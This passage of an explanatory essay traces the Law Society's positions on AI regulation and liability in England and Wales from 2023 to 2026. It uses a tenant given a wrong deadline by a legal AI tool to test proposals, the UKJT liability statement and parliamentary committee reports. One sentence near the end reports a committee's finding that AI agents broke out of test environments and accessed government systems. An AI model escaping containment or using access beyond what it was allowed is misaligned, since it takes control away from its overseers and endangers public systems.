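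Under the Law Society's proposed due diligence system, Moss & Hale would have to ask Quillmark how often the tool got deadlines wrong and keep a record of the answer. That record could help Ruth, though small claims procedure gives her limited means of obtaining it. A shared test of legal tools would probably cost less and reveal more than hundreds of small firms asking Quillmark the same questions.

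### Appeals and insurance

The Law Society wanted appeal mechanisms guided by regulators. An appeal would be useful if Moss & Hale had wrongly refused to represent Ruth, because the firm could change its mind, but an appeal could not restore the tribunal deadline. As a client, Ruth can already complain about poor service to the Legal Ombudsman, which is free to use and can order lawyers to pay compensation, so it may be a better option than court. But anyone in England and Wales may sell general legal advice, so if Quillmark had sold its tool directly to Ruth, she would normally have had no legal regulator or ombudsman to complain to. The Legal Services Board found that clear routes to complain or seek redress were among the weakest protections in the existing standards for consumer legal AI. New appeals would help most with tools sold directly to consumers, but Parliament would first have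 to give someone authority over the sellers.

Insurance could make more difference to whether Ruth is paid. The Law Society asked the government to support insurers and bring them together with businesses, technologists, consumer organisations and regulators to cover AI risks. Solicitors already carry professional indemnity insurance, as Barcan+Kirby's *Nippon Life Insurance sues OpenAI for invalid legal advice* points out, while someone who relies on an AI tool alone may have nobody to claim against. A policy might also require Moss & Hale to check deadlines. But liability insurance pays only when the insured person is liable, so clearer rules are still needed.

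Parliament had already combined liability and insurance for self-driving cars. Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, if an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer generally compensates the victim and can then claim against whoever was responsible. A similar rule for legal tools would let Ruth claim from Moss & Hale's insurer, which could better afford to investigate Quillmark and Orrin. The firm would probably pay a higher premium and charge more than £40. Parliament would also have to make companies that sell tools directly to the public buy insurance, and insurers might refuse to cover a new company with no record of how often its tool's answers were wrong.

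## July 2023 to December 2026: the government's course and the Law Society's later calls

The Law Society kept asking for legislation while ministers considered the responses to the white paper. It repeated its recommendations before the UK hosted the first AI Safety Summit in November 2023. *Law Society makes regulation recommendations ahead of AI Safety Summit*, published by Today's Family Lawyer, lists seven recommendations. The list still includes legislation on unacceptable uses of AI, mandatory transparency in public services and a definition of meaningful human intervention, but it omits rules on liability, which the Society had called an urgent need in June. Nick Emmerson, by then the Society's president, said members needed "further clarity on legislation" and on how ministers would deal with discrepancies across sectors.

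### February 2024: ministers wait, but look again at developers

The UK government replied to the consultation in February 2024. Ministers accepted that AI would "ultimately require legislative action in every country", but said they would legislate only when they were confident it was right. They still planned to introduce a duty of due regard later if it proved necessary. In the meantime, they gave regulators £10 million to build their technical skills and asked several of them to publish their plans for AI by the end of April.

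Most respondents shared the Law Society's concern about liability. They thought existing routes to redress were inadequate, and a majority doubted that applying the five principles through existing law would allocate responsibility fairly. Businesses, trade associations and unions sent most of the responses, so the concern extended beyond claimants' lawyers. But respondents disagreed about the solution and about who should be liable. Just under a third wanted the government to clarify liability, and about a quarter of those who suggested improvements wanted new legislation and regulatory powers.

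Ministers replied that there was "no easy answer" and left compensation law unchanged. In 2023 they had thought it premature to take specific action on large language models, but their initial analysis now suggested that regulating AI by its use did not hold the developers of the most capable general-purpose systems to account, even though those developers could do much to reduce the risks. Ministers were therefore considering binding requirements for a small number of companies, and the options included model licences and permits before sale.

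This brought them closer to the Law Society's position on dangerous capabilities, but not on high-risk contexts. A licensing scheme for the most powerful models would not cover simple software that stops someone's benefits, and it might not help anyone get compensation.

The Law Society made more progress on transparency. Ministers required all central government departments to use the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, a format for publishing information about the algorithmic tools that public bodies use in decisions. But the requirement was a matter of policy, and the Society had wanted a legal duty.

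### 2024 and 2025: consumer protection and a promised law

In May 2024 the Law Society published the interim report of 21st Century Justice, its project on reforming civil justice. Experts at a project workshop said that doing nothing about AI legal services was not an option. They thought quality standards would be useful but hard to enforce, and they favoured new regulation while the market was still immature, according to Legal Futures' *Single online entry point for legal disputes “should be hosted by HMCTS”*. The Society itself promised only to work with the government, the SRA and the Legal Services Board to "explore ways to close current regulatory gaps", which might or might not lead to a new law.

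Labour won the general election in July 2024. In the King's Speech, which sets out a government's plans for legislation, the new government promised to seek legislation placing requirements on the developers of the most powerful AI models. The Law Society's press release on the speech did not mention AI. The Society missed an obvious opportunity to ask for the promised law to cover liability or high-risk uses, but the speech covered dozens of bills, so the omission doesn't prove that the Society had lost interest.

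No bill followed in 2025. In October, a witness told a parliamentary committee that ministers had reportedly delayed the consultation into the new year, according to a UK Parliament transcript. The witness also said the government had described the bill's scope as "tomorrow's models, not today's", which would exclude most of the systems already affecting people.

The Law Society spent much of this period responding to narrower consultations, which it lists in *AI and lawtech*. In February 2025 it asked for a compensation fund for copyright owners and for legal consequences when AI developers ignore an owner's decision to reserve their rights. In April it told the Ministry of Justice that the law on computer evidence in criminal trials had to keep up with technology. Evidence from faulty accounting software had helped convict innocent people in the Post Office Horizon scandal, and the Society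 wanted the technical standards and performance of such systems to be reviewed and disclosed.

The Law Society also repeated its general position in June 2025, at least for legal technology. In the project's final report, as quoted in Legal Futures' *Law Society calls for “one-stop shop” AI platform for civil justice*, it supported a market safeguarded by "adaptable, principle-based regulation and firm legislation". This was close to its blended approach of 2023. The summary of recommendations in the Law Society's *21st Century Justice Final Report* (2025) is vaguer and mentions only a market "safeguarded by regulation".

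### December 2025: evidence to MPs and peers

On 17 December 2025 Janis Wong, the Law Society's policy adviser on data and technology law, gave evidence to Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights for its inquiry *Human rights and the regulation of AI* (2025). The chair, Lord Alton, asked whether existing law was adequate and whether the government could regulate AI without new legislation. Wong replied that any regulation "must take a principled approach" based on values such as fairness, accountability and explainability, with assessments to measure whether organisations were meeting them. Wong did not directly ask for an Act, but Louise Hooper, a barrister on the same panel, said a government bill was required.

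Some of Wong's evidence was close to the Society's 2023 response. Wong favoured an approach based on risk and principles if the UK regulated further. Wong also said that permitting uses of AI that the EU had banned would mean departing from the EU on values as well as rules, and warned that a definition of AI could be too technical to be effective or so broad that it caught low-risk software.

Wong was clearer about the limits of data protection law. Wong said that under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, organisations no longer needed an individual's consent for automated decisions, and that just informing people was not enough to protect them. The Act treats a decision as solely automated if it involves no "meaningful human involvement", and ministers can make regulations about what that phrase covers. The Law Society therefore got part of the definition it wanted, but in an Act that campaigners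 believed had weakened people's protection.

Ellen Lefley of JUSTICE pointed out that people had a right to information about fully automated decisions, but no equivalent right when AI merely contributed to a human's decision. The Law Society had asked in 2023 for transparency in both cases. Hooper wanted to put the government's transparency standard into law because public bodies were not recording all the algorithms they used.

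When Lord Murray asked whether liability for AI harm needed specific legislation, Hooper said it would need "some kind of legislation". Lefley agreed that the law should spread liability across the supply chain. The chair then moved on for lack of time before Wong had answered, so the transcript does not show the Law Society's view on liability at that point.

In the last question, Lord Dholakia asked each witness to recommend two things to the government. Wong, the Law Society's witness, did not choose legislation, but asked ministers to draw on the expertise of solicitors and other legal professionals and to keep leading international discussions on human rights and technology. Lefley recommended transparency and human rights checks, while Hooper recommended two private members' bills on AI and told the committee "to be brave".

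### January 2026: the AI Growth Lab

The Law Society's next submission seemed to go further in that direction. The government had proposed an AI Growth Lab, in which companies would test AI products under supervision and regulators might relax rules that hindered them. In legal services, this could mean changing the rules on reserved legal activities, such as representing someone in court, which only authorised people may do.

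*The legal sector needs clarity more than flexibility* (Law Society, 2026) argued that lawyers needed practical guidance on existing rules "instead of changing or introducing new regulation". It said that two-thirds of lawyers already used AI but were unsure whether they had to anonymise client data before entering it or whether a lawyer always had to oversee the tool. Ian Jeffery, the Society's chief executive, said the main obstacles were uncertainty, cost, data and skills, not the burden of regulation. He also wanted Parliament to oversee any changes to legal regulation.

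This is compatible with the 2023 response, although that response asked for legislation. The white paper concerned the whole economy, including employers and public bodies that might use dangerous AI without any specialist regulator. The Growth Lab response concerned legal services, where solicitors already have a regulator, compulsory insurance and duties to their clients. The Society can consistently ask Parliament for new protections where they are missing and oppose weakening them where they exist. It had also asked for "firm legislation" on lawtech seven months earlier, and it did not withdraw that request in January.

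The Law Society's later calls on liability are harder to reconcile with its 2023 position. It wanted guidance on, among other things, whether the solicitor, the firm, the developer or the insurer is responsible when AI gives wrong legal advice. In 2023 it had wanted explicit regulations to settle that kind of question. SRA guidance could set out how a firm should supervise its tools, but it could not make a developer compensate the firm's client. The Society's emphasis had moved from changing the law to explaining it, although it did ask for consumer protection in tools sold to the public.

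The Law Society's position here also fits its commercial interest more closely than its 2023 position did, because keeping reserved work for regulated professionals protects solicitors from cheaper competitors as well as clients from bad advice.

### March to July 2026: proving harm and the UKJT's answer

Jeffery returned to liability in March 2026, telling the Law Gazette that it should be "easier to legally prove what caused AI harm" and who should pay. He also asked for clearer guidance on professional standards when practitioners use AI, but guidance probably could not meet his request on liability. To make proof easier, Parliament could require courts to presume that a defective system caused the harm unless its supplier showed otherwise, or the courts could relax the test for causation as cases arose, but Jeffery did not say which he wanted.

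He was welcoming work by the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce (UKJT), an expert group that publishes statements on how English law applies to new technology. Its chair is Sir Geoffrey Vos, the Master of the Rolls, who is the senior civil judge in England and Wales. The taskforce consulted on a draft statement about AI in January and February and released the final version on 7 July, according to 4 Pump Court's *The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026).

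*Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, drafted by Lavy, Munden and colleagues, dealt with harm that nobody had caused deliberately. Whittaker, who belonged to the expert group that supported the drafting, explained in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* that it left out data protection and the use of AI by public authorities.

Their reasoning concerns the people and companies behind an AI system, since nobody can sue the system itself. If the parties have a contract, its terms will usually decide who bears the loss. Otherwise the main route is negligence, and the taskforce saw "no conceptual reason" why the courts could not apply it to AI. Someone who uses AI carelessly is likely to be liable for foreseeable harm, as is the developer of a tool built for a narrow purpose. The developer of a general-purpose model will usually be less likely to be liable, because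 the model has so many uses that it is hard to show the developer should have foreseen a particular one.

The taskforce was stricter with professionals. According to A&O Shearman's *AI liability*, it considered that a professional who fails to oversee an AI system's outputs is likely to be negligent, and that one who fails to investigate a new tool before using it is likely to breach their duty. A professional might also be negligent for not using AI, and the taskforce gave the example of a radiologist who misses a cancer that an AI system could have detected.

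The first of two important limits concerned strict liability under the Consumer Protection Act, which generally applies to AI only when it forms part of a physical product, so it may cover a defective robot but usually not a chatbot. The Law Commission is reviewing how the Act applies to pure software, and Whittaker thought closing the gap might require legislation.

The other was the difficulty of proving causation when nobody can explain a system's answer. The taskforce thought courts could draw inferences against a defendant that had failed to keep records, or use experts to rerun the system with different safeguards. It also pointed to *Fairchild*, a 2002 case about workers who developed mesothelioma after several employers had exposed them to asbestos. They could not prove whose asbestos had caused the disease, so the House of Lords allowed them to succeed by showing that an employer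 had materially increased the risk. Courts have not extended that approach beyond personal injury.

Matthew Lavy, who led the drafting, told the Law Gazette that the causation gap was more theoretical than real, though it might remain uncertain until courts had decided cases. This may be too optimistic. Courts have found ways round difficult questions of causation, but they can do so only when someone can afford to bring a case.

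### What the statement changes for the tenant

The statement would help Ruth, the tenant who got a wrong deadline from an AI tool that Moss & Hale offered under its own name without checking the answer. The taskforce thought a court would probably treat a chatbot's statements as a business's own if the business presented the chatbot as speaking with its authority. This view and the taskforce's view on oversight weaken the firm's defence that it chose and tested the tool carefully.

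Ruth might not have to prove that Moss & Hale was careless. The taskforce said that an NHS trust could be liable to a patient for a fault in another company's diagnostic tool, even if the trust had taken all reasonable steps, because it cannot delegate its duty to protect the patient. A court might hold that a law firm owes its clients a similar duty, but Ruth could not count on that, because the taskforce's example involved a hospital and physical injury.

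Her claim against Quillmark, which sold the tool, is less certain. The developer of a narrow legal tool may owe a duty of care, especially if it should have known that errors were likely and hard to detect. But the taskforce doubted that a developer would normally count as making the chatbot's statements, and Ruth had lost only money. Quillmark might defeat her claim on either ground. Orrin, which developed the underlying model, would be safer still if it could show that Quillmark had not tested the model properly for housing law.

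Strict liability would not help Ruth. The tool was pure software, which the Consumer Protection Act does not cover, and the Act compensates for death, personal injury and damage to private property, not a lost chance to recover rent. Parliament would have to extend the Act to both software and financial loss before she could recover anything under it.

The statement might persuade Moss & Hale to settle. That could be its most useful effect for Ruth, because it doesn't reduce the cost of technical evidence against Quillmark.

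The taskforce can only describe the law, and its statement does not bind judges, although they have adopted its earlier statements on cryptoassets and smart contracts, as Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?* noted. Lavy said the drafters deliberately gave no opinion on what the law should be. Ministers therefore cannot fairly treat the statement as expert advice against legislation, even though SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026) summarised it as finding no need for a special liability regime. A court may be able to decide a claim under existing law but reach a result that Parliament would consider unfair.

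The Law Society welcomed the statement. Brett Dixon, its vice-president, called it "an important step" and said it gave members "much needed clarity" on when they could be liable for using AI or failing to use it. In the comments reported by the Law Gazette, Dixon did not ask for legislation to fill the gaps. The statement largely answered the Society's question from January about responsibility for wrong advice, but it did not make harm easier to prove, a change Jeffery had wanted in March.

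### AI in the courts, and the missing AI bill

The Law Society's work on AI in the courts during 2026 was also mainly about guidance. New Law Journal reported that in May Jeffery called for training, good governance, "new rules on transparency" and clear guidance for lawyers and the public. In the reported comments, he did not ask for an Act, and such rules need not come from one, because they can be made through court procedure rules or judges' practice directions.

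By then others were asking for legislation more directly. On 14 September 2026 the Joint Committee on Human Rights, which had heard Wong's evidence, published *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026). It called for a dedicated AI bill, a new regulator, a ban on the most dangerous uses, and rules based on principles and risk for the rest. This resembled the Law Society's 2023 proposals, although the Society had not asked for a new regulator in its public summary.

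The committee was also firmer on liability, saying that powerful developers had "far too much freedom" to pass it on to the organisations using their systems, which often had fewer resources and less ability to prevent harm. According to Rijo's *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* (2026), the committee's 20 recommendations included due diligence duties for developers. These duties could give an injured person better evidence, but whether they also gave a right to compensation would depend on how Parliament drafted them.

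On 18 November, a second committee, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, published *Guardrails for growth* (2026), which identified gaps in the UK's control of advanced AI, including liability and redress, statutory access to models and the power to stop dangerous systems. The committee wrote that AI agents had recently broken out of test environments and accessed government systems.

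In a statement from the Prime Minister's Office on 30 November, Andy Burnham, who had taken office that summer, called on countries to agree that humans must always remain in control of AI. He warned that systems might soon improve themselves without human direction. Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

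Human control in this sense is much broader than the meaningful human intervention that the Law Society had asked ministers to define. A government could keep control of advanced AI and still let officials approve automated benefit decisions without reading them. Business Quarter reported in December that Burnham wanted international principles before a dedicated British AI bill. More than three years after the white paper, the UK still had no general AI Act.
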